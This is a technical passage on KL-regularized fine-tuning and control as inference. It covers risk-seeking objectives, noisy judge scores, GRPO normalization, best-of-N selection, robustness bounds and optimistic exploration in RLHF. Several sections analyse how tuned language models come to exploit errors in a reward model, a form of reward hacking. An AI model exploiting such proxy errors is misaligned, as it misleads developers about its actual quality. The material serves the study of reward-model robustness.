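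Watson and colleagues call control as inference inherently "risk seeking". This is true of methods that, like theirs, condition the transitions on success, but it is too broad for control as inference in general, since Levine's frozen version is neutral. In Watson's version, the probability that a step is optimal is proportional to exp(−α × cost). Here α corresponds to 1/β in the risk-sensitive objective, and it must be positive for low-cost outcomes to be more likely.

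They also consider some risk-seeking useful because it speeds up the search for a good trajectory. Their algorithm raises α as the average cost falls. If α gets too high, the optimizer exploits random disturbances and produces trajectories the real system could not follow.

Ito and Kashima connect the frozen and unfrozen versions through a single parameter, the order of a Rényi divergence. They keep the true transitions and look for the policy whose distribution of runs is closest, by this divergence, to the distribution of successful runs. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence and the policy is neutral. Higher orders give risk-averse policies. As the order falls toward 0, the policy approaches the risk-seeking one that exact inference produces.

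Whether the policy seeks risk depends on the direction of the KL divergence. According to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, minimizing KL(policy's runs‖successful runs) gives the neutral policy, while minimizing KL(successful runs‖policy's runs) gives the risk-seeking one. The second procedure amounts to collecting successful runs and training the policy to imitate them, as in fine-tuning on high-scoring samples. Lucky runs are overrepresented among the successful ones, so the policy learns to repeat the gambles that produced them.

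### Fresh noise in reward scores

The earlier example shows how this applies to a judge model if the judge draws a new error every time it scores a response. The errors are still ±1 on half of the reference probability mass, the true rewards are still zero, and β is still 0.5.

A policy gradient method samples a response, scores it, and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to the score. Over many samples the +1s and −1s cancel, so the expected update is the same as with a perfect judge. This leaves only the −β KL(π‖π_ref) term of the objective, which the reference policy maximizes. The noise makes single updates more erratic, so training needs more samples, but it doesn't pull the model toward the noisy half.

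Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, gives a different result. The version with exponential weights samples responses from the reference policy, weights each one by exp(score/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. The noisy half gets an average weight of 3.76 and ends up with a share of 0.79, just as it did with fixed independent errors. But every noisy response now gains equally from the noise alone, whereas with fixed errors the gains went to the overrated responses.

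The effective reward for exponentiated noise comes from control as inference. Hahami and colleagues derive it as follows for a response y whose uncertain reward has a known distribution.

1. If the reward is r, the probability that the response is optimal is exp(r/β).
2. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives P(optimal given y) = E[exp(r/β)].
3. By Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the probability of y given optimality is proportional to π_ref(y) E[exp(r/β)].
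4. An exponential tilt with reward r̃(y) would be proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̃(y)/β). The two match if r̃(y) = β log E[exp(r/β)].

(As before, rewards need an upper bound for the first step to define a real probability. With a Gaussian distribution the step is only formal, but the final formula still makes sense.)

Hahami and colleagues describe this rule as the Bayesian-optimal way to use an uncertain reward, if optimality is defined as in the first step and robustness is not a concern. The result depends mostly on that definition. Conditioning on optimality raises the probability of a +1 from 50% to 98%, just as it made the long shot seem likely to pay off. Holding the reward distribution fixed, as Levine did with the transitions, gives the plain mean instead. Averaging the ordinary KL-regularized objective over the uncertain rewards also gives the mean, because E_π[r] is linear in r.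 KL regularization alone therefore does not imply the optimistic formula.

Granados and colleagues point out that earlier work on control as inference assumed deterministic rewards. They explicitly add a fictitious reward distribution, proportional to p(r) exp(r/β), with its own KL penalty. In their algorithm, a negative β makes this distribution pessimistic.

Exponentiating scores need not favor noise if the scores contain none. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train models on mathematics problems with the objective τ log E_π[exp(r/τ)], where the average covers the responses that the model samples for one problem. Ordinary policy gradients multiply each update by the reward minus its average. Theirs uses

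τ (exp(r/τ)/E_π[exp(r/τ)] − 1),

which puts more emphasis on problems that the model rarely solves. When an automatic check of the answer always gives the same verdict, the only randomness is the model's own sampling. With a noisy judge, the same formula would reward noise. In the running example with τ = 0.5, the average multiplier at the start of training is +0.29 for noisy responses and −0.29 for exactly scored ones. Without a KL penalty, the noisy half would eventually take all the probability.

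### Normalized scores

Policy gradients can stop being neutral to random rewards even without an exponential. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Noise in the scores changes the standard deviation, and therefore how much each score counts.

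*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this on tasks with random outcomes. Each model stated the probability of a yes-or-no event, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the stated probability is accurate. In a simulation, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest available value, 1% or 99%. Its predictions missed the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, against 0.2 points without the division by the standard deviation. Two other policy gradient algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated predictions.

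They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average error was 29 points for GRPO and at most 4 for the alternatives. Clipping, a common limit on the size of updates, introduced no bias in either experiment.

Overconfident predictions gain a little most of the time and lose a lot occasionally, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the large losses too little weight. When the likely outcome occurs, all confident predictions in the group get similar rewards, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the differences between them. When the unlikely outcome occurs, the rewards are far apart, so the standard deviation is large and dividing by it shrinks the differences.

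Whether normalization favors a noisy reward depends on how often the noise is positive or negative. Suppose that one response in a group of G gets a noisy score and all the others score exactly 0. Normalization turns a positive score of any size into √(G − 1) and a negative one into −√(G − 1). Noise of ±1 with equal probability therefore averages out. A response that scores +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise has a mean score of zero but gains on average, and it loses if the signs are reversed. Normalization thus favors frequent small gains, while the exponential favors rare large ones.

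### Practices that turn fresh noise into a preference

Several common practices select responses before the noise has averaged out. The table shows how much probability the noisy half ends up with in the running example, assuming many samples.

| Method | Share of the noisy half |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, new score for every sample | 0.50 |
| Exponential weights, one score per response | 0.79 |
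| Exponential weights, mean of 4 scores | 0.62 |
| Best of 2 | 0.50 |
| Best of 4 | 0.69 |
| Best of 16 | 0.99 |

Reusing scores is the simplest of these practices. If a developer scores each response once and keeps training on the saved scores, the fresh noise becomes a fixed error. A policy gradient method that can adjust every response separately then converges to the exponential tilt of the saved scores, and the noisy half ends up with 0.79 of the probability.

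A model is better protected from random rewards when it can't distinguish the lucky responses from the unlucky ones. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, each of 10,000 questions had one saved outcome, but the model saw only which of 20 categories a question belonged to. It had to give the same predictions for hundreds of questions, so their random outcomes averaged out and the unnormalized methods stayed calibrated. Reward-weighted regression lacks this protection because it exponentiates each score before the model averages over similar responses.

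Under best-of-N selection, a noisy response in the example wins if at least one candidate scores +1 or if all candidates score −1, which has probability 1 − 0.75^N + 0.25^N. With two candidates, noise helps a response as often as it hurts. With 16, nearly every winner is a noisy response that happened to score +1. Drawing new noise for the next prompt does not prevent this, since each selection still relies on a single score per candidate. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winners, it learns to produce noisy responses even without selection.

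Particle resampling steers a language or diffusion model while it generates. The system runs many partial outputs in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. If the expected number of copies is proportional to exp(score/β), fresh noise has the same effect as in reward-weighted regression. This effect can also compound across stages. If independent noise of ±1 enters the weights at three successive stages, the average multiplier of a noisy output is 3.76³, or about 53, and the noisy half's share rises to 0.98.

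Averaging several scores for the same response before taking the exponential reduces the preference for noise. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², averaging m independent scores cuts the bonus from σ²/(2β) to σ²/(2βm). In the example, averaging 4 scores per response reduces the noisy half's share from 0.79 to 0.62, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.53. Averaging the exponential weights instead makes them vary less, but they converge to 3.76, so the full bonus remains. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that the judge makes every time, such as giving long answers too much credit.

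## KL regularization as protection against a wrong reward

Other research holds that regularization makes a policy cautious and protects it against mistakes in the reward, including mistakes that recur every time an output is scored. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved a version of this for maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. They showed that the regularized policy is the best one against an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then changes the reward, but only in certain ways. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to KL penalties and described which changes the adversary can make.

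### A game against an adversary

Suppose a model can give two answers, with proxy rewards of 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. The exponentially tilted policy then gives the answer with the higher proxy reward 73% of the time.

| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Lowest mean reward the adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Exponential tilt | 1.73 | 1.62 |
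| Always the better answer | 2.00 | 1.31 |

The policy that looks best on the proxy reward does worst against the adversary because it is predictable, like a player who always picks rock. The tilt does best. For each policy, the last column equals the mean proxy reward minus the KL penalty. This equality holds in general and can be proved in a few steps.

1. Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward.
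2. Treat Δ as if it were the reward. No policy can push the regularized objective above the soft value, so every policy π satisfies E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].
3. Allow the adversary only changes with E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the change costs the policy at most β KL(π‖π_ref).
4. The altered reward is r̂ − Δ. Its mean is therefore at least E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref).
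5. The adversary can force exactly this value by choosing Δ = β log(π/π_ref). This choice is allowed, because the average of π/π_ref over reference responses is 1.

Together these steps give

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min E_π[r̂ − Δ], over all Δ with E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

Fine-tuning picks the policy with the highest value of the left side, so it also picks the policy with the best worst case. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a more general duality that covers any convex penalty. For an entropy bonus, they found that the adversary's penalty for lowering a reward grows exponentially with the size of the reduction.

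In the example, the worst change for the tilt lowers the reward of the better answer by 0.38 and raises that of the other by 0.62. Both answers are then worth 1.62, which is the soft value. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this as the indifference typical of game-theoretic equilibria, where a player who mixes several actions gets the same payoff from each. Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward even without a penalty. This result is less informative when the policy chooses a single response, because the worst-case reward is then the same for every response and every policy is optimal for it.

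### The set of tolerated reward changes

The condition E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 always allows the adversary to raise rewards. To lower the reward of some responses, the adversary has to raise the reward of others by enough that the average over reference responses increases, because the soft value of Δ is never below its mean.

The adversary can cut a response's reward by at most β log(1/p), where p is the response's reference probability. This limit is about 0.7β for a response with probability one half and 13.8β for a response with probability one in a million. The protection can therefore cover large overestimates of rare responses, as long as the proxy underrates enough of the other responses.

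The set grows with β, approaching all changes that don't lower the average reward of reference responses. As β approaches zero, the set shrinks toward the changes that lower no reward, which means no protection. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. With strong regularization, the agent withstands a large cut in the reward for moving toward the pill, but the value of its objective is lower.

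The original version used an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. With that bonus, the two answers have a guaranteed value of 2.31, which is more than either is worth. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this happens because every reward function in their set is easier than the original reward. They were also surprised to find that a larger entropy bonus shrinks the set. In their follow-up, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), they concluded that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on, and that a developer who wants robustness should train on a more pessimistic reward.

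Brekelmans and colleagues attribute these results to the missing reference policy. If the reference policy gives n answers equal probability, the KL divergence from it is log n minus the policy's entropy. The two objectives then differ only by the constant β log n, so they have the same optimal policy. Subtracting that constant lowers the guarantee from 2.31 to 1.62 and brings the original reward back into the set. A constant that doesn't affect the policy's behavior can therefore change how robust the policy appears.

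The set isn't unique either. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* starts from a set of uncertain rewards and derives the penalty from it.

For the KL penalty, this 2021 paper derives a smaller set with a different shape, although the resulting objective is the same. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the largest set that works for all policies at once. Any reward change outside it has a positive soft value, so exponentially tilting the reference policy by that change would give a policy that loses more reward than its KL penalty.

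### How the risk-seeking and adversarial readings fit together

The soft value is the result of two optimizations, one by the policy and one by the adversary:

soft value = max over π of min over Δ of E_π[r̂ − Δ].

The formula is risk-seeking because the maximum over policies raises the soft value above the mean reward of the reference policy. The minimum over reward changes keeps the soft value below the reward of the best response. In the two-answer example, the mean is 1.5, the soft value is 1.62 and the best reward is 2. The optimism in the soft value comes from the model's choice of responses. For any given policy, the KL penalty is the amount subtracted from the expected reward to protect against certain reward changes.

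This protection doesn't depend on how reliable a score is, because the worst-case change, β log(π/π_ref), depends only on how much tuning has raised the probability of a response. The adversarial interpretation also doesn't change the tuned model, which is still the exponential tilt. In the earlier example, where half of the reference probability mass has errors of ±1, the noisy half still ends up with 79% of the probability.

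A developer who wants to penalize uncertainty itself needs a second adversary that makes the reward distribution of each response more pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues give this adversary a separate KL penalty, with a coefficient β′ that can differ from the β that restrains the policy. For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β′), which includes a variance term that the ordinary KL penalty lacks.

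### A bound on the exploited error

A real reward model has whatever errors its training produced, and these need not lie in the adversary's set. Step 2 of the proof holds for any Δ, however, so we can replace Δ with the error ε:

E_π[ε] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(ε/β)].

The left side is the average error that the tuned model exploits. The last term is the soft value of the error, the value that the objective would reach if the reward consisted of nothing but errors. Since r = r̂ − ε, subtracting both sides from the mean proxy reward gives

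mean true reward ≥ promised value − soft value of the error.

This holds for every policy, including one whose training stopped early. If the soft value of the error is zero or negative, the error is in the adversary's set and the mean true reward is at least the guaranteed value. But if fixed errors average zero over reference responses and are not all zero, their soft value is positive, so they are outside the set and the guaranteed value must be lowered by that amount.

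In the example with errors of ±1, the proxy reward consists entirely of error, so the soft value of the error equals the promised value of 0.43. The guaranteed true reward is therefore 0, and the model achieves exactly 0. The table compares this example with the earlier ones of Gaussian errors and rare bad outputs.

| Example | Promised value | Soft value of the error | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
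|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of ±1 on half the mass, β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Independent Gaussian errors, β = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rare bad outputs, β = 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.08 | −0.90 | −0.60 |

The bound is exact in the first row because the tuned policy is the exponential tilt of the error. In the Gaussian case, the policy also selects for true quality, so it exploits less error than the bound allows.

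The bound doesn't depend on how the developer trained the policy, so any positive number c can take the place of β on the right-hand side. For Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ_ε, the best choice of c gives

E_π[ε] ≤ σ_ε √(2 KL(π‖π_ref)).

In the Gaussian example, this limits the exploited error to 1.12, and the guaranteed true reward rises from 1 to 1.38. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same square-root limit for the gain in any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also shows that the true reward improves less when the proxy overestimates it.

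If the errors all lie in an interval of width M, tuning can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) derives this bound, which has no exponentials. In the example with errors of ±1, M is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.66 nats, so the bound is 1.15, while the actual change is 0.76. Above 2 nats the bound is uninformative because it exceeds M, and the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

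### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the true reward before subtracting the KL penalty. In the example with errors of ±1, the guaranteed true reward is 0, but subtracting the penalty leaves −0.33. If divergence does real harm, the developer has to subtract the penalty from the guarantee.

A lower limit on true reward also doesn't ensure that fine-tuning improves it. In the example with rare bad outputs, the untuned model has a mean true reward of −0.01, which could fall to −0.90 under the guarantee. It actually falls to −0.60, which is nearly as bad. The guarantee weakens as β decreases, because the soft value of the error approaches the reward model's largest overestimate on any possible response. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(ε/β) can be infinite, in which case the guarantee sets no finite lower limit.

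*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the penalty limits how far the policy can move but training still maximizes the same faulty proxy. The inequality supports this view. At a given β, the soft value of the error depends only on the reward model's errors on responses from the reference policy, so the developer can reduce that value only by improving the reward model.

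## Preferring uncertain rewards on purpose, to explore

Suppose a developer collects new labels on the tuned model's responses and retrains the reward model on them. In the example with errors of ±1 on half of the reference probability mass, overrated responses make up 78% of the tuned model's output, so they get most of the labels, and retraining lowers their scores. Underrated responses make up only 1% of the output and get hardly any labels, so a good response's low score can go uncorrected for many rounds.

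The argument for optimism is that a learner that scores uncertain responses too high will try them and find out how good they are, whereas one that scores them too low may never discover its mistake. The optimistic learner will produce some poor responses along the way. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the principle to work by Lai and Robbins (1985) on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward.

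Optimism makes sense only for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data removes, like the coin's unknown bias in the earlier example. A bonus for randomness that more data can't remove, such as the variation in a slot machine's payouts, would never fade, so the learner would keep playing the machine even when there was nothing left to learn about it.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, applies the exponential utility to epistemic uncertainty. An agent plays episodes of L steps in an environment with S states and A actions per state. The agent doesn't know the mean rewards or the transition probabilities, but it starts with prior beliefs about both and updates them after each episode.

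Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent is uncertain about Q*, so K-learning uses an upper bound on its certainty equivalent, τ log E[exp(Q*/τ)]. The average runs over the agent's beliefs. The bound, K(s, a), comes from working backward from the last step:

K(s, a) = μ̂(s, a) + bonus(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

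V(s) = τ log Σ exp(K(s, a)/τ), summed over actions a.

Here μ̂ and P̂ are the agent's current estimates of the mean reward and the transition probabilities. If the agent has tried the action n times and its belief about the mean reward is Gaussian with variance σ²/(n + 1), the bonus at step l is

(σ² + (L − l)²) / (2τ(n + 1)).

The σ² term covers uncertainty about the reward, and the other term covers uncertainty about the transitions, which matters more when many steps remain. The σ² term is the same variance bonus that Hahami and colleagues derived for uncertain scores, with τ in place of β, but here it shrinks as the agent gathers data.

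The first line is a soft Bellman equation. It links the value of an action to the value of the next state, and it is "soft" because V replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation. The equation takes an ordinary average over next states, so the agent is risk-neutral about random transitions, and the bonus depends only on uncertainty that comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(K(s, a)/τ). This is a Boltzmann policy with temperature τ, which is also the exponential tilt of a uniform reference policy with β = τ. The temperature therefore sets both how much uncertainty raises an action's value and how randomly the agent acts. Without the uncertainty bonus, the method reduces to soft Q-learning, which O'Donoghue notes has no performance guarantee.

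K-learning's guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. After T steps, the regret averaged over the prior is at most

2√((σ² + L²) T X A log A (1 + log(T/L))),

where X is the number of states, counting a state separately for each step at which the agent can visit it. Since X is at most LS, the bound is of order L^{3/2}√(SAT), ignoring logarithms. The average loss per step therefore shrinks toward zero. The known lower limit for any algorithm is of order √(LSAT), a factor of L below the bound, although O'Donoghue cautions that the two results rest on different assumptions.

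### Why the risk parameter has to change

A bandit problem with A actions has no states or transitions to learn, which makes the role of τ easier to see. With a fixed τ, O'Donoghue's argument limits the regret after T rounds to about

τ T log A + σ² A (1 + log T)/(2τ).

The first term is the reward lost by acting randomly. It grows in proportion to T, because a fixed temperature keeps the agent experimenting long after the best action is clear. The second term is the sum of the bonuses, and it becomes very large if τ is too small. The τ that best balances the two terms shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so O'Donoghue's schedule lowers τ over time. With ten actions and σ = 1, τ falls from 1.04 in the first round to 0.25 in round 100 and 0.033 in round 10,000.

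Lowering τ makes the agent more risk-seeking, since the bonus is divided by τ. An action tried ten times has a bonus of 0.18 in round 100. If the agent has still tried it only ten times by round 10,000, the bonus is 1.37, which makes the agent more likely to try it again. An action tried 1,000 times by then has a bonus of only 0.015.

The agent can also choose τ in each episode by minimizing its upper bound on the optimal value. This is a convex optimization problem, and the resulting policy has a regret bound at least as good as the schedule's. In O'Donoghue's simulated bandits with ten actions, the optimized version beat the schedule, and both beat a standard optimistic algorithm. Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess from the agent's beliefs and acts on it, did better than all three. But when the prior was wrong, Thompson sampling did very badly, while K-learning did only slightly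 worse than before.

A harder test used a 30 × 30 grid in which an agent acting at random would reach the rewarding corner about once in a billion episodes. K-learning with an optimized τ had the lowest regret of seven methods. An agent that took random actions 5% of the time had about six times as much. (On a 10 × 10 grid, a version of Thompson sampling won.)

### Exploratory bonuses in preference-based fine-tuning

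Online RLHF works in rounds. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far, tunes the policy on it, samples new pairs of responses from the policy, and has people or a judge model compare them. Estimating the uncertainty of each score is expensive for large language models, so several methods put the optimism into the training of the reward model instead. They minimize

preference loss(r) − κ × soft value(r),

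where κ is a positive weight. The idea is that among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, training should pick one that promises a lot, and such a model should give high scores to responses that nobody has compared yet.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that this bonus leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged under a KL penalty.

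1. Since only score differences affect the preference loss, we can shift all the scores for a prompt until Z = 1. The reward is then r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the policy that results from tuning on r.
2. Substituting this into the soft value, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], gives β log E_ref[π/π_ref]. The average of π/π_ref over reference responses is the sum of all the probabilities under π, which is 1, so the bonus is β log 1 = 0.

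The bonus is zero for every policy, which leaves only the ordinary preference loss.

But the result depends on the shift in step 1. If nothing fixes the overall level of the scores, the combined loss has no minimum, because adding a constant to every score raises the bonus without affecting the preference loss or the policy. If we fix the average score of reference responses at zero, the bonus equals β KL(π_ref‖π), by the earlier formula for the premium over the mean. This bonus does vary between policies, and it pushes them away from the reference policy. SELM, an earlier method, does the equivalent by subtracting the score of a reference response. Li and colleagues accept that such adaptations make the losses used in practice work, but argue that the adaptations don't carry over to other penalties. With forward KL or Hellinger penalties, the original bonus favors responses that the reference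 policy already produces often.

The repair makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference policy as well. For a KL penalty, the new bonus is the average, over reference responses, of a decreasing function of π(y), such as −π(y) or 1/π(y). Training then lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy produces often, which leaves more probability for rare ones. This needs no extra sampling and no estimate of uncertainty, but rarity is a crude substitute for uncertainty, because some rare responses, such as gibberish, are already known to be bad and don't need more labels.

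Li and colleagues tested the repair over three rounds of training on two language models, using an existing reward model to supply the preferences. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method, with a KL penalty | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Original bonus, no adaptations | 78.4% | 73.1% |
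| Best earlier method with adaptations | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| Repaired bonus, three variants | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The win rates are measured against the model before training. The original bonus gives exactly the same win rate as DPO, as expected from the proof, and the repaired versions gain one to three points.

The gains were larger in an experiment on hard mathematics problems, where exploration should matter most. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 problems that a Qwen2.5-7B model had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. On three test sets, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 62–63% with the bonus, compared with 57% with DPO. They applied the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, to avoid suppressing good answers, so some of the gain could come from penalizing bad answers more heavily rather than from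 exploration. In the chat experiments, the variety of word sequences in the sampled responses barely changed.

### Regret bounds with a KL penalty

Other work adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to each response's score. In each round, Zhao and colleagues' KL-UCB algorithm fits a reward function to past observations, adds the bonus, and samples a response from the reference policy exponentially tilted by the total. It then observes a noisy reward for that response. Regret here compares each round's policy with the best policy on the true objective, including the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove that this regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, whereas the usual rate without a penalty is √T.

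The reason goes back to the identity for the objective, by which a policy π falls short of the best policy π* by β KL(π‖π*). Suppose the optimistic score exceeds the true reward by Δ(y), which is never negative. Then

β KL(π‖π*) ≤ E_π[Δ²]/(2β),

as a proof in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) shows. The average runs over the responses that the policy itself samples, so the errors that cause the loss are also the errors that new observations reduce. Without optimism, much of the loss could come from underrated responses that the policy almost never tries.

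With a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared error in the reward estimate. After n observations of a response, that squared error is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total loss over T rounds grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself, about 1/√n, and the total grows like √T.

The advantage disappears when β is small. For a bandit with K actions and T rounds, Ji and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order K(log T)²/β and a nearly matching lower bound of order K log T/β, but only if β is at least √(K/T). Below that threshold, regret is of order √(KT), the same as without a penalty. With a million rounds, the threshold is 0.002 for 4 actions and 0.1 for 10,000. They also warn that logarithmic regret on the regularized objective doesn't guarantee optimal regret in plain reward. A strong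 penalty makes the target easier to reach partly because it moves the target closer to the reference policy.

Explicit optimism may not be necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, get logarithmic regret by tuning on the current estimate with no bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential tilt can't reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so every response has some chance of getting a label. But the same factor appears in their regret bound, and it grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In their simulations, which used six actions and β = 1, optimism reduced regret only slightly, but they didn't test the small values of β at which a bonus should help most.

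*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic bound for optimistic learning to a broad class of penalties, using preference labels instead of numerical rewards. Sampling without a bonus was again competitive in the paper's simulations, which had ten actions.

### New labels or a frozen reward model

All of these guarantees require new feedback on the responses that the policy selects. In the earlier example, the response has Gaussian uncertainty of σ = 1, and with β = 0.5, exponentiating the uncertain reward multiplies its weight by 7.4. If each label equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the labels on average confirm the original estimate, then after n labels the reward's variance falls to 1/(n + 1) and the factor of 7.4 falls to exp(2/(n + 1)).

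| Labels on this response | Extra weight from uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.2 |
| 99 | 1.02 |

The labels have to come from a source that measures the true reward, not from a judge model that repeats the same errors. The reward model also has to be able to learn from the labels. Zhao and colleagues assume that the true reward function is among the candidates they fit, and without that assumption some errors can survive any amount of data. (Choosing which responses to label is a separate problem.)

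With a frozen reward model, only the first row of the table applies. The uncertain response keeps its extra weight of 7.4 throughout training, and the developer gets the drawbacks of exploration without improving the reward model. When learning from a fixed dataset, researchers therefore usually score uncertain responses pessimistically by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it, as Wu, Yang and colleagues note.

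## Estimating the soft value from samples

Exploration methods add optimism on purpose, but an algorithm can also add it by accident when it estimates a soft value from noisy scores or a limited number of samples. Language models write one token at a time and diffusion models remove noise in many small steps, so an algorithm that steers these steps has to estimate how good an unfinished output will become.

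### The soft value of an unfinished output

Let x be a partial output, such as half a sentence or a half-denoised image. Its soft value is

V(x) = β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β) | x],

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference policy might finish x. A model that picks each next state x′ with probability proportional to π_ref(x′|x) exp(V(x′)/β) samples exactly from the exponential tilt. To make the probabilities at each step sum to one, we have to divide them by exp(V(x)/β). When we multiply all the steps together, the intermediate soft values cancel, which leaves exp(r̂/β) from the last step and Z from the first.

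*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a method that needs no fine-tuning. At each denoising step, the method draws several candidates from the pretrained model and selects one according to its estimated soft value.

The mean reward of a partial output is not enough for this purpose. Suppose that one partial output always ends with a reward of 1, and another ends with 0 or 2, equally often. Both have a mean of 1, but at β = 0.5 their soft values are 1 and 1.66, so the tilt gives the second one 3.76 times as much weight. That is the right choice if the rewards are accurate, because the model also controls the remaining steps and will reach the reward of 2 in 98% of cases. (If the gap between 0 and 2 comes from fixed errors in the reward model, the extra weight goes to errors.)

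*Diamond Maps* (2026) describes this value function as the core quantity that most reward alignment methods have to estimate, and as intractable for standard diffusion models. Noise in the scores biases estimates upward, small samples bias them downward, and common shortcuts estimate a different quantity instead of the soft value.

### Noise in the scores pushes the estimate up

Suppose an algorithm has to compute the soft value of a state with several possible next steps. Step i has reference probability p_i and true value Q_i, but the algorithm only has an estimate Q_i + ε_i. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_i². The estimated soft value is

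V̂ = β log Σ p_i exp((Q_i + ε_i)/β).

To find its average, we can expand V̂ in powers of the errors.

1. The first derivative of V̂ with respect to ε_i is π_i, the probability of step i under the exponential tilt. Since the errors average zero, the first-order terms vanish.
2. The second derivative with respect to ε_i is π_i(1 − π_i)/β.
3. The mixed derivatives don't matter, because independent errors have zero covariance.

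This leaves

average overestimate ≈ (1/2β) Σ π_i(1 − π_i)σ_i².

The factor π_i(1 − π_i) is zero for steps that the model never or always takes, so errors matter most when probability is spread over several steps. If there are many steps and each is rare, 1 − π_i is close to 1 and the overestimate approaches σ²/(2β), the usual upward bias from exponentiating noise. If all the steps share one error, V̂ shifts by that error and is correct on average.

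The formula assumes errors are small compared with β. An exact comparison is possible for two equally likely steps, each with a true value of zero and its own error of +1 or −1.

| β | Exact average overestimate | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.465 | 2.500 |
| 0 (hard maximum) | 0.500 | infinite |

The real overestimate levels off at 0.5, the same as from taking the larger of the two estimates. An unregularized learner therefore also overestimates, and by more.

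### G-learning

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, takes this kind of hard maximum when it updates an action's value toward the observed reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) attribute its slow early learning in noisy environments to the resulting winner's curse. The algorithm later needs many updates to correct its inflated early estimates.

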